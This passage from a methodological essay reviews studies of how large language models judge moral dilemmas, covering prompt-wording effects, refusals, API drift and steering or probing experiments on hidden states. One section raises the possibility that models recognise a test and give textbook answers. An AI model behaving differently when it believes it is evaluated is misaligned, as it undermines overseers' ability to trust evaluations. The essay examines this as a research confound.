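| Case described instead of named | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

When Himmelreich described the case or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, all four models said yes at least 94% of the time. He concludes that the trolley finding does not hold up. That seems right, because a gap between models that closes under two reasonable rewordings is poor evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

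His explanation for GPT-4o's low score is less convincing. He argues that "Should I…?" sounds like a request for advice, which triggers refusals that hide a utilitarian default. But the described version also asked "Should I…?", and GPT-4o said yes every time. When asked "Should you…?", GPT-4o stopped refusing but mostly answered no.

Approval seems to be low only when the prompt names the case without describing it and also asks what someone should do. Describing the case raised approval to 100%, and asking about permissibility instead raised it to 99%. Changing "I" to "you" kept both features and raised approval only to 38%. Some of GPT-4o's unclear answers were requests to clarify which version of the problem the user meant, which a description would settle. But this ambiguity can't fully explain the low score, because the permissibility question also left the case undescribed.

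Himmelreich calls the question about permissibility "neutral" only in the sense that it asks about the act regardless of who performs it. He does not claim that it shows what the model thinks better than other questions do. The figures of 14%, 38% and 99% each describe GPT-4o's response to one prompt, and there is no more reason to treat one of them as its real view than another.

GPT-4o-mini's near-perfect score is no more reliable. Himmelreich also asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, and offered the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". GPT-4o-mini chose the yes answer 91% of the time, which contradicts its answers to the original question. Both reasoning models answered the reversed question correctly.

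### Refusals and the footbridge

On the footbridge dilemma, the wording mattered most for the other three models. The table gives the percentage of replies that approved of pushing, with the percentage of refusals in brackets.

| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 92 (0) |
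| o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 (0) | 53 (0) |
| o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

When Himmelreich described the case, the two reasoning models often approved of pushing and the other two never did, so he considers the footbridge finding partly confirmed. On the permissibility question, however, the model that approved most often was GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. The description also states that the person's body will stop the trolley. A model given only the name of the dilemma has to supply that fact itself, and people who doubt that the plan would work approve of it less.

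A refusal is best treated as a missing answer. Pfeffer and colleagues left refusals out of one of their charts, which raises o1-mini's approval of pushing from 40% to 60%. The 60% figure is right only if the missing answers would have split the same way as the others. Approval would be 40% if they had all been no and 73% if they had all been yes. For o3-mini on the original prompt, the same calculation gives a range from 2% to 88%, so we can learn almost nothing about its verdict from this prompt.

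A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model would otherwise approve. When Himmelreich reversed the order of the answer options, o3-mini's refusals fell from 86% to 52%, and "no" answers made up the whole difference, rising from 12% to 46%. When the prompt described the case, the refusals disappeared altogether, but most of the answers were "yes".

The reversal also shows how much the order of the options can matter. Researchers can detect this effect by asking every question in both orders and comparing the results. Averaging over the two orders removes a simple preference for the first option, but it would not fix a comparison in which one order triggers more refusals than the other.

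### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich ran the original lever prompt on GPT-4o twice, on 5 March and on 14 March. The share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI reported the same model version both times. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries, given 1,000 answers in the first session and 100 in the second. The rate was steady during the first session, between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter.

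He suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model. He can't check because he did not save the code OpenAI attaches to each reply to identify the system that produced it.

Researchers could easily mistake a change like this for a moral effect. If a researcher had asked about a stranger on 5 March and about a brother on 14 March, the drop would have looked like an effect of family ties. Alternating the two versions within one session prevents this. Himmelreich collected all his rewordings on 14 March, so the comparisons between them are fairly safe from this problem. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers can avoid it entirely.

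### How much a neutral edit changes

To tell whether a change in the verdict is large, researchers need to know how much the verdict changes after an irrelevant edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or asked for more information.

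The researchers counted how often the verdict on a changed version differed from the verdict on the original.

| Change | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Trivial detail changed | 6.9% |
| Background sentence removed | 7.9% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 8.1% |
| Sentence added to make the narrator look better or worse | 10.8% |
| Rewritten in the first person without forum language | 21.3% |
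| Rewritten in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

The first three edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider this largely noise, because 8.3% of the unedited posts did not get the same verdict in all three runs. But they counted a verdict as changed when one run on the edited post differed from the most common verdict in three runs on the original, and random variation causes that less often than it causes disagreement among three runs.

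If a model gives its less common verdict 10% of the time, three runs will include a disagreement 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. By this reasoning, noise causes a mismatch in roughly 3 to 6% of cases, not 8.3%. Even without this correction, GPT-4.1's verdicts changed after 7.3% of the neutral edits but differed between runs on only 3.9% of the original posts. Neutral edits therefore probably do change some verdicts.

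The edits may not have been entirely neutral. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts from across the experiment and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they rarely flagged the same posts.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than any neutral edit, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva take as a sign that models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant. But in the prompts in their appendix, the models had to choose between the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, and between phrases like "At_Fault" for the rewritten ones. A narrator can be at fault without being an asshole, so some verdicts may have changed because the labels did. Asking about the original posts with the new labels would separate the two effects.

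The results for changed instructions are also hard to compare with the rest. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested these changes on 100 unedited posts, chosen so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily, which inflates the last three rows of the table. The instructions in the system message were also shorter and worded differently, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of moving them.

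Without instructions, the models often gave practical advice and no verdict. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted these replies into the five categories. In a check on 59 replies, it agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with the other only 56%, and it chose "no verdict" about twice as often as they did. Sorting errors probably account for some of the 55%. But they can't easily explain all of the drop in verdicts that blamed only the narrator, from 38% to 9%. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot without asking for a ruling may get a much gentler response than these experiments suggest.

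Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used paraphrases as their neutral edits. They took moral dilemmas with two options and changed the presentation in one of three ways:

- **Values.** They retold the scenario so that it emphasised values favouring the option the model had rejected.
- **Time.** They described one option in terms of its immediate consequences and the other in terms of its long-term ones.
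- **Vividness.** They described the rejected option more concretely.

The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the option labels the second time, to reduce the influence of answer order. The table shows how often each change reversed the choice, with the figure for the matching paraphrases in brackets.

| Model | Values | Time | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0% (14.3%) | 11.5% (15.5%) | 12.9% (12.7%) |
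| Mistral-7B | 33.4% (12.4%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 9.6% (8.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% (13.1%) | 26.1% (13.3%) | 12.5% (9.2%) |

The effect of vivid language mostly disappears when paraphrases are used as a baseline, as does the effect of time in two of the three models. Only the change in emphasised values clearly exceeds the baseline in all three. Without this baseline, a researcher might report that vivid language reverses about one moral choice in ten. These are small models, and larger ones may well have a lower baseline.

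Such a baseline is especially useful for interpreting flip rates, because random changes in opposite directions add up in a flip rate but cancel in an average shift. If an edit turns 6% of verdicts from right to wrong and another 6% from wrong to right, the flip rate is 12% and the average shift is zero. Reporting both measures shows whether an edit pushes verdicts mostly in one direction or changes them about equally in both.

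### Reasoning in newer models

The four models in Himmelreich's experiment date from July 2024 to April 2025, and newer models may not be as sensitive to wording. Madur tested five newer ones in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Ten of the 100 scenarios came in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of those ten, with or without reasoning. But ten pairs are too few to rule out that rewording would change a fifth of the verdicts.

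Madur's experiment is also a better test of what Pfeffer and colleagues wanted to know, because it kept each model's weights the same and changed only the reasoning setting. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of the verdicts. Some of those changes may be noise, since repeating a prompt in the same mode gave inconsistent verdicts in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

Reasoning also did not make the models generally more utilitarian. Madur asked them to name the ethical theory behind each verdict. With reasoning, the share of answers labelled utilitarian rose from 43% to 48% for DeepSeek and from 30% to 34% for GPT-5.5, and barely changed for the other three. None of these shifts was statistically significant, and the labels are only the models' own descriptions. Qwen averaged 2,639 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Claude averaged only 33, about a sentence or two, so Claude's stable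 verdicts are weak evidence about what longer reasoning would do.

The models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge dilemma. In these scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. Madur treats this result as suggestive because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

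Himmelreich suggests that reasoning makes verdicts more robust to rewording, since o3 and o3-mini answered the lever question almost the same way in every wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results cast doubt on this. They gave the instructions in three ways and counted how often a model's verdict stayed the same in all three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict stayed the same for 69.2% of posts with reasoning and 67.8% without. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3, the model it is based on. The large improvement, from 58.9% to 78.4%, was between GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, but these models differ in much more than reasoning, as do the models Himmelreich compared.

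### Famous dilemmas and signs of a test

A model may answer a trolley problem by repeating a verdict that appears often in its training data. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with an unfamiliar story that has a similar structure. An air traffic controller has cleared the lone pilot of a light aircraft for an emergency landing. A plane with five people on board then needs the only runway, and whoever does not land will die.

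GPT-4o turned the trolley in 100% of its answers but gave the runway to the five in only 75.2%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 100% and 45.6%. Llama 3.1 70B always saved the five in both stories. Aya-23 35B showed the opposite pattern to GPT-4o and Qwen, turning the trolley in 30.4% of its answers and giving the runway to the five in 100%.

Schelb and colleagues call the two stories equivalent, but the controller must take back a permission already given, while the trolley driver has made no such commitment. That reversal may have counted against the controller in GPT-4o's and Qwen's judgements. The controller also only lets the pilot crash, whereas the driver steers the trolley into a man, which could explain Aya's change. A single new story can't separate these explanations from familiarity with the original. If several new stories each differed from the original in a different way,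 a drop across all of them would point more clearly to a memorised answer.

Researchers can also keep the familiar trolley problem but change a decisive fact, for example by leaving the side track empty. If a model still hesitates to divert the trolley, it is probably answering the usual version of the problem.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and give the answers a test seems to call for. Madur's prompt began "You are participating in a moral philosophy research study", which might encourage textbook answers. The sentence was there both with and without reasoning, so its effect should mostly cancel out of that comparison. But the models might give different verdicts to someone asking for help. Running the scenarios without the sentence, or as part of an ordinary request for advice, would show whether it matters.

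A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a hypothetical dilemma as real. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, Himmelreich found 28 footbridge replies in which o1-mini treated the question as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services. It never did this with the lever dilemma, and this difference confounds any comparison between the two. Reading the replies is enough to catch this mistake. It is harder to detect when a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

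### When a verdict should change

If a sentence about the weather changes a verdict, the model has made a mistake or its answers are noisy. Other edits add information that could justify a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sometimes added an admission by the narrator, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which a good judge would not always ignore. They also added the opinions of friends, which are weaker evidence because the friends may have heard only one side. Of all these additions, criticism of the narrator by friends shifted verdicts towards blame the most, by 4.3 percentage points.

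In a harder case, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. He ended his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models blamed nobody. In the edited version, he ended by saying that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had intended this kind of edit to help the narrator, but three of the four models now blamed him.

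The forum's question, whether the narrator is the asshole, covers both the act and the person. The new ending is irrelevant to whether he should have tried to change her mind, because he had already done it, but it does affect whether he is treating her well, because he no longer seems to consider her side. To test for an error, the researcher would have to ask about the act alone.

Changing the question can also change which answer is correct. GPT-4o-mini almost never said that the user *should* push the stranger off the footbridge, but it usually said that pushing was *permissible*. These answers are compatible, because an act can be permissible without being required. However, o3 said that the user should push in 43% of its replies when the case was described, but called pushing permissible in only 9% when the dilemma was merely named. Anything a person morally should do must also be permissible,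 so how the case was presented probably affected the answers.

A shift in point of view might also be informative. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, and a careful reader allows for that. The same events seem better established in neutral third-person narration. If models reasoned this way, rewriting a post in the third person should usually help the narrator. But after a shift in point of view, 1,852 verdicts changed towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 changed the other way. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, so random changes would also increase blame.

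Hwang and colleagues' value framing, which had the largest effect in their experiment, adds more information than they intended. In one of their examples, a post with a harmful ideology becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader of the second description no longer knows that the ideology is harmful, and could reasonably be less willing to censor the post. Their largely automatic quality check rated the preservation of facts highly on average, but some pairs could still describe different situations.

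Researchers can settle such cases by showing the model both versions together and asking whether they differ in anything that should affect the verdict. If the answer is no but the model gives different verdicts when shown each version separately, it is inconsistent by its own standard. If the model identifies a difference, the researchers can remove it and run the pair again.

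## Directions, neurons and features found by comparing activations

A prompt edit that changes a model's verdict must first change its hidden states. Researchers can subtract the hidden states on one version of a prompt from those on the other, much as Greene's group subtracted brain scans. The result contains every difference between the versions, including unintended ones. Unlike with brain scans, researchers can also add the difference back into the model's hidden states during a run and see whether the answer changes.

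### The difference vector

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both versions of every pair.
2. Record the hidden state at one layer and one token, usually the last token of the prompt.
3. Subtract the hidden state on version B from the one on version A, and average over the pairs.
4. Read the result as a direction, as a ranking of neurons or as a set of features.

For *n* pairs, the difference vector at layer ℓ is

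v_ℓ = (1/n) Σ_i [h_ℓ(A_i) − h_ℓ(B_i)]

where h_ℓ(A_i) is the hidden state on version A of pair *i*. This equals the mean over all A versions minus the mean over all B versions, so researchers can also compute it from two sets of unpaired texts. Pairing keeps names, plot and length from piling up on one side.

The last token is a convenient place to compare activations when both versions of a prompt end in the same word, because any difference there must come from the changed words.

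Researchers can treat the vector v as a direction and score any new text by dividing the dot product v · h by the length of v. A high score means the text resembles the A versions along this direction. To rank neurons, researchers average the difference in each neuron's activity and sort the neurons by the size of that average.

### When a violent verb always comes with intent

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for intentional harm, so she writes pairs like "The driver rams the cyclist on purpose" and "The driver bumps the cyclist by accident". Suppose also that the model's hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises by 1 when the harm is intended, and the second rises by 3 when the verb is violent.

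| | "bumps" | "rams" |
|---|---|---|
| by accident | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| on purpose | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

Her pairs use only two of the four cells, so the difference vector is (2, 4) − (1, 1) = (1, 3). Its cosine is 0.95 with the verb axis and only 0.32 with the intent axis, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because each would contribute the same mixture of verb and intent. When the vector is used to score new sentences, "rams by accident" gets 4.1 and "bumps on purpose" gets 1.6, so a detector for intentional harm would rank the accident higher.

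Crossed pairs separate the two. She needs all four sentences to compute the main effect of each factor:

- intent: [(2, 1) − (1, 1) + (2, 4) − (1, 4)] / 2 = (1, 0)
- verb: [(1, 4) − (1, 1) + (2, 4) − (2, 1)] / 2 = (0, 3)

The four cells would also show an interaction between wording and intent. If violent wording made the model respond more strongly to intent, the two differences in the first line would be unequal.

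### Steering as a causal test

A direction may reflect information that the verdict does not depend on. To test this, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector during a run:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a number α, to a model's activations. A larger α strengthens the effect, and a negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction. If the model's verdict moves steadily as α changes, the verdict is sensitive to something in v. Steering applies the same vector to many prompts, whereas activation patching copies activations from one particular run into another.

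Successful steering does not show which part of the vector changed the output. Suppose the invented model's score for "wrong" is half of the second number, so it depends only on the verb. Adding (1, 3) to the state for "bumps by accident" raises the score from 0.5 to 2, and the researcher might conclude that intent drives the verdict. Adding the crossed vector (1, 0) would leave the score at 0.5.

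Two common checks would miss the mistake, because a vector for violent verbs could pass both. One is to add random vectors of the same length, which shows whether any push would have the same effect. The other is to steer the model on unrelated text, which shows whether the push damages the model in general.

### Neurons that differ between versions

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs like "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". They paraphrased a smaller set of contrasts to get 284 pairs, for instance by changing "morally" to "ethically". For each pair, they computed the difference between the two prompts' MLP outputs at the last token in each layer. They then added these differences at ten layers at once and measured the change in the model's preference for words like "acceptable" over words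 like "wrong".

To decide which changes counted, they also steered the model on neutral prompts such as "The weather today is" and set a threshold so that 95% of those changes fell below it. At the best strength, 1.2, the change exceeded the threshold in the expected direction for 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%).

That result is weaker than it looks, because Liga and Yu set the threshold using strengths of up to 1.0, and the neutral prompts might also have moved further at 1.2. At 1.0, only 3.5% of the moral pairs exceeded the threshold, which is about what neutral prompts would give. Liga and Yu acknowledge a related problem, that they chose the best strength on the same pairs they used to report the result.

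In a second test, they nudged only the neurons with the largest differences in two late layers, 28 and 31. With five neurons per layer, they report that all 284 pairs "flipped" and then flipped back when they reversed the nudge. With one neuron per layer, 89% did. A change of 0.039 in the score was enough to count as a flip, which alters the odds between words like "wrong" and words like "acceptable" by about 4%. A flip therefore didn't require the model to switch from "wrong" to "acceptable", and it already preferred the permissive words for 253 of the 284 prompts before any steering.

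The direction of the changes is not informative either, because Liga and Yu first tested each vector at low strength and reversed its sign if the score moved away from "acceptable". After that step, even a random vector would usually push the score towards "acceptable". They list tests with random vectors among the checks still to do.

All 852 steered outputs on the neutral controls matched the unsteered ones, which rules out gross damage from steering. Both versions of a pair also end in the same words, so the last word cannot explain the difference. But "lives" is a more appealing reason than "face" in tone as well as in ethics, so tone could explain it. Neurons this close to the output may also simply raise the probability of "acceptable" whatever the prompt is about.

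Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond consistently across many pairs of statements. They compared, for example, "One should always come to the aid of a stranger in distress" with "It's acceptable to ignore a stranger's suffering if it doesn't affect you". A neuron counted as a "moral neuron" if it passed two thresholds:

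- It was more active on the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of pairs.
- The difference in activity was larger than about 0.005.

Many neurons that have nothing to do with morality can pass the first threshold by chance. With 100 pairs, such a neuron would reach 60% about 3% of the time, and 55% about 18% of the time. A model with 100,000 neurons would therefore have roughly 3,000 false candidates at 60%, or 18,000 at 55%, before the second threshold removes any.

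Schacht and Lanquillon then set the selected neurons to zero (ablation) while the model wrote its replies. A probe trained to tell moral from neutral content scored the replies with and without the ablation. When they ablated neurons linked to care, some models wrote less empathetic replies, and increasing the same neurons' activity occasionally made replies more empathetic.

This is some evidence that the neurons affect what the model writes, but the probe measures how moral a text sounds, not whether the model judges an act right or wrong. Replies may have lost their moral tone because they became less coherent. Strong ablation sometimes made the text less cohesive, and some neurons linked to sanctity overlapped with patterns of punctuation and sentence structure. Ablating an equal number of random neurons would help to separate a specific effect on moral tone from a general loss of coherence.

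Using the same subject in both statements controls for topic, but not for wording such as "one should always" versus "it's acceptable", or for the negation in "doesn't". Pairs that used each of these phrases with both helpful and harmful advice would control for those differences too.

### Labels for neurons in trolley problems

A list of neurons is of little use until researchers know what each neuron responds to. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* uses Transluce, a tool that finds the texts on which a neuron is most active and generates a description of what those texts have in common. The researchers ran 54 moral prompts, including 15 trolley problems with different mechanisms, such as a lever, a bribe or a military order, and another 16 with the same lever but different people on the tracks.

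They classed a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "rights", but excluded 88 neurons where the match was misleading. By this rule, about 5% of the neurons the tool surfaced were ethics-related, for both trolley problems and policy questions.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that neurons for a prompt's setting dominate the top of every list and that the model attends to whichever surface feature varies. They also proposed that the prompt's vocabulary selects a set of features and that the moral conclusion follows from that selection. In the October version, they present the proposal about vocabulary as a hypothesis. They also report that ethics-related neurons are about four times as common among the ten highest-scoring neurons of a trolley prompt as in its full list. That ratio falls to about two if they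 relabel one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people.

The October version also gives a simpler explanation for one of the main findings. In 7 of the 16 identity prompts, but only 1 of the 15 mechanism prompts, a neuron described in terms of pulling a lever was among the five highest-scoring neurons that had no ethics label. The word "lever" appears in every identity prompt but in fewer than half of the mechanism prompts. The lever was the one thing the identity prompts held constant, so this neuron was not good evidence that the model attends to what varies between them.

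The verdicts also changed. In June, the researchers wrote that varying people's identity did not reverse the utilitarian conclusion. When they recoded the replies under a stricter rule, only 8 of the 16 replies to prompts that varied identity clearly recommended pulling the lever. Seven made no clear choice, and one recommended doing nothing, in a case with five wealthy people on one track and a homeless person on the other.

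Because the numbers stay at five against one, the death toll cannot explain differences between the lists. But some mechanisms, such as bribery and deception, matter morally in their own right, so changing the mechanism changes more than the wording. The tool also records activity over both the prompt and the reply, which means an ethics-related neuron may be responding to the model's own argument. The study had no non-moral prompts for comparison, so it is unclear whether 5% is a lot. The researchers also did not change any neuron's activity, and the study therefore gives no evidence that the verdict depends on the neurons they found.

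### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons are awkward to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(h) d_i

Each d_i is the vector of one feature, f_i(h) is the feature's strength, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero on any one token. Researchers usually train the autoencoder on ordinary text, so its features do not depend on the moral pairs.

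A researcher can still choose the wrong feature. In the invented example, one feature might have the vector (1, 0) and respond to intent, while another has the vector (0, 1) and responds to violent verbs. If she picks the feature closest to the mixed vector (1, 3), she will choose the one for verbs. She can notice the mistake by reading the texts that activate it, which is harder to do with a single mixed direction. In other tests, features that looked moral responded mostly to the cue word "morally".

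Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied both difference vectors and features to *Moral Foundations Theory*, a psychological theory that divides people's moral concerns into a few domains. Their version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study covers both the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

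They had about 200 scenarios for each moral foundation, and about 200 more in which someone breaks a social convention. For each foundation, they subtracted the mean hidden state on other scenarios from the mean on that foundation's scenarios. To select features, they compared each foundation's scenarios with the convention-breaking ones, which removes whatever the model represents about rule-breaking in general.

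Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, each direction separated labelled posts from a comparison group, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. Some of these differences are small, and choosing the best layer makes them look larger. They still suggest that models learn something about the foundations before being trained to follow instructions. That training strengthened some of the distinctions in Llama and Mistral and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

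The features were more specific than the moral foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, according to descriptions that GPT-5.1 wrote from the texts that activated them most.

To test for a causal effect, Yu and colleagues steered the models with each foundation's difference vector while the models answered a standard questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. In 20 combinations, they also steered with the sum of the ten features closest to the foundation's vector. This had a larger effect than the full vector in 17 of the 20, perhaps because the full vector also contains differences irrelevant to the questionnaire.

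The 68 successes partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose each model's layer by how well it responded to the strength of steering. A vector that made a model agree with any statement would also raise the questionnaire score. But a general tendency to agree does not easily explain why steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology in the way psychologists would expect from the moral foundation involved.

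Stories about broken conventions also describe someone doing something disapproved of, so comparing moral violations with them rules out disapproval alone as the explanation for a difference in activations. The two groups still differ in topic, since stories about care tend to mention pain and stories about sanctity tend to mention the body. As in Greene's battery, the groups consist of different stories, so they can also differ in how serious or upsetting the events are. A feature found this way might respond to physical suffering and be just as active on a medical leaflet.

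### Probes and the neutral text they use

Researchers can also find a direction by training a probe, the method that brain researchers call decoding. A common kind computes the probability that a hidden state comes from version A:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probability is high for A versions and low for B versions. The weights then serve as the direction. Unlike a difference vector, they take into account how much the hidden states vary within each version, so a small but consistent difference can affect the direction more than a large, inconsistent one.

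A probe is no less vulnerable to confounds. On the pairs about the driver and the cyclist, it could reach 100% accuracy by using intent, the verb or any combination of the two.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on the small base model OLMo-2 1B, one for each of the five foundations above and one for liberty. Each probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched in length, grammar and topic. A probe with 2,049 parameters can almost always separate 64 training sentences, so only its accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on is informative. At its best layer, each probe classified all of its test sentences correctly, but there were at most 16 per probe, and a probe with a true accuracy of 80% could plausibly get the same result.

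Reblitz-Richardson examined how the six moral directions relate to one another and compared them with six non-moral contrasts, such as past against present tense and formal against informal style. If the model had only a general detector for moral content, the moral directions would coincide, with cosines near 1, whereas if it treated the foundations as unrelated, the cosines would be near 0.

| Six directions | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
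|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Matched separately to each | 0.26 |
| Non-moral contrasts | Matched separately to each | 0.01 |
| Non-moral contrasts | One shared set | 0.53 |

The last row shows how a poor choice of neutral text can create a spurious result. This can happen with difference vectors because they all subtract the same neutral mean. Let m₁ and m₂ be the means of two unrelated sets of sentences and n the mean of the neutral set, with all three vectors at right angles to each other and of length 1. The difference vectors m₁ − n and m₂ − n have a dot product of 1 and each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 1/2 even though the two sets are unrelated.

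Matching the neutral sentences separately removes this artefact, so the 0.26 for the moral foundations does reflect something they share, though it may not be morality. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main explanation left to test. The non-moral comparison is also a rather weak test, because the six foundations all belong to one subject, while there is no reason to expect tense and style to share a direction. Six kinds of emotional but morally neutral event would be a better comparison.

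Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other, such as care against authority. On average, the directions of the two foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction (measured by squared length), compared with 4% for two foundations not in the dilemma. The rest may reflect the conflict itself, as the paper proposes, or other differences between the dilemmas and neutral sentences, such as the dilemmas' mentions of nurses and protocols.

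### Crossing the type of question with the right answer

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used a two-by-two design much like the one with the driver and the cyclist. The first factor was whether the question was framed around a rule ("Given the social rule that…, is this action acceptable?") or consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"). The second was whether the action was labelled acceptable in the benchmark that supplied the scenario. The training set had 180 examples in each cell.

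Probes found one direction for the type of question and another for the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores along the first direction correlated at 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with the right answer. For the second direction, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The crossing excludes an important confound. If most questions about rules had described forbidden acts, a direction for "rules" might have been a direction for "wrong" instead. The low correlation of 0.03 counts against that. But the design does not separate an appeal to rules from the words that express it, so Shi wrote 32 test questions with new phrasings and compared the probe with simpler classifiers that use only the text.

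| Classifier | Questions like those in training | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 100% | 59% |
| Frequencies of single words | 100% | 50% |
| Frequencies of word pairs | 100% | 44% |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 88% | 75% |

Shi treats the probe's lead over the word-frequency classifiers as evidence of some generalisation. But a list of keywords did better than the probe, and the probe's 59% means 19 correct answers out of 32, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in five.

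There is a similar hint in the results for one of the four sources, where both types of question begin with "Given that". A probe trained on the other three sources classified only 52% of its questions correctly. The other sources had more distinctive wording, and accuracy was 90 to 100% when Shi held each of them out in turn. The source also partly predicts the type of question, so the first direction may contain differences in writing style between the benchmarks.

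Steering along the first direction changed the model's preference for "acceptable" by more than twice as much as steering along either of two random vectors. Shi reports that positive steering made "acceptable" more likely for all four kinds of question, which suggests a general push towards approval. Shi's evidence against this comes from ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences favour opposite answers. Steering corrected three of the ten answers to questions about rules and changed none of the answers to questions about consequences.

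Three changed answers are too few to support a strong conclusion. Shi also acknowledges that the model may have been too confident in its other answers for them to change, in which case a general push would produce the same pattern. The reported numbers also conflict for questions about rules where the action is acceptable. One table gives a shift of +2.03 at layer 10, while another gives −1.08 for what appears to be the same layer and dose.

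Removing the two directions from the hidden state at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the verdicts. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, so steering along a direction can shift a verdict that does not normally depend on it.

### Vectors for rival theories

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, criticise Shi's experiment for lacking a control to test whether the vector's effect is general or specific to reasoning about rules. If a vector makes a model reason about rules, one built the same way for consequences should have a different effect.

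They tested this with Kantian ethics, a deontological theory based on rules, and act utilitarianism, which is based only on how much welfare an act produces. For each theory, they compared a model's hidden states when it was told to apply the theory with those when it was given a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on new dilemmas. Another model scored how far each reply applied each theory, from 0 to 1.

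They measure *selectivity* as the change in the score for the intended theory minus the change in the score for its rival. If a Kantian vector raised the Kantian score by 0.10 and the utilitarian score by 0.09, its selectivity would be 0.01. If they measured only the Kantian score, they would count the vector as a success.

Telling the model which theory to use raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with a selectivity of about 0.75 to 1. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors, in contrast, moved both scores in much the same way. Even at the higher of the two main doses, their effects on each score differed by at most a few hundredths, and they sometimes produced the same reply word for word.

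The geometry explains why. Xu and Sun split the two vectors into a shared part *s* and a specific part *d*:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

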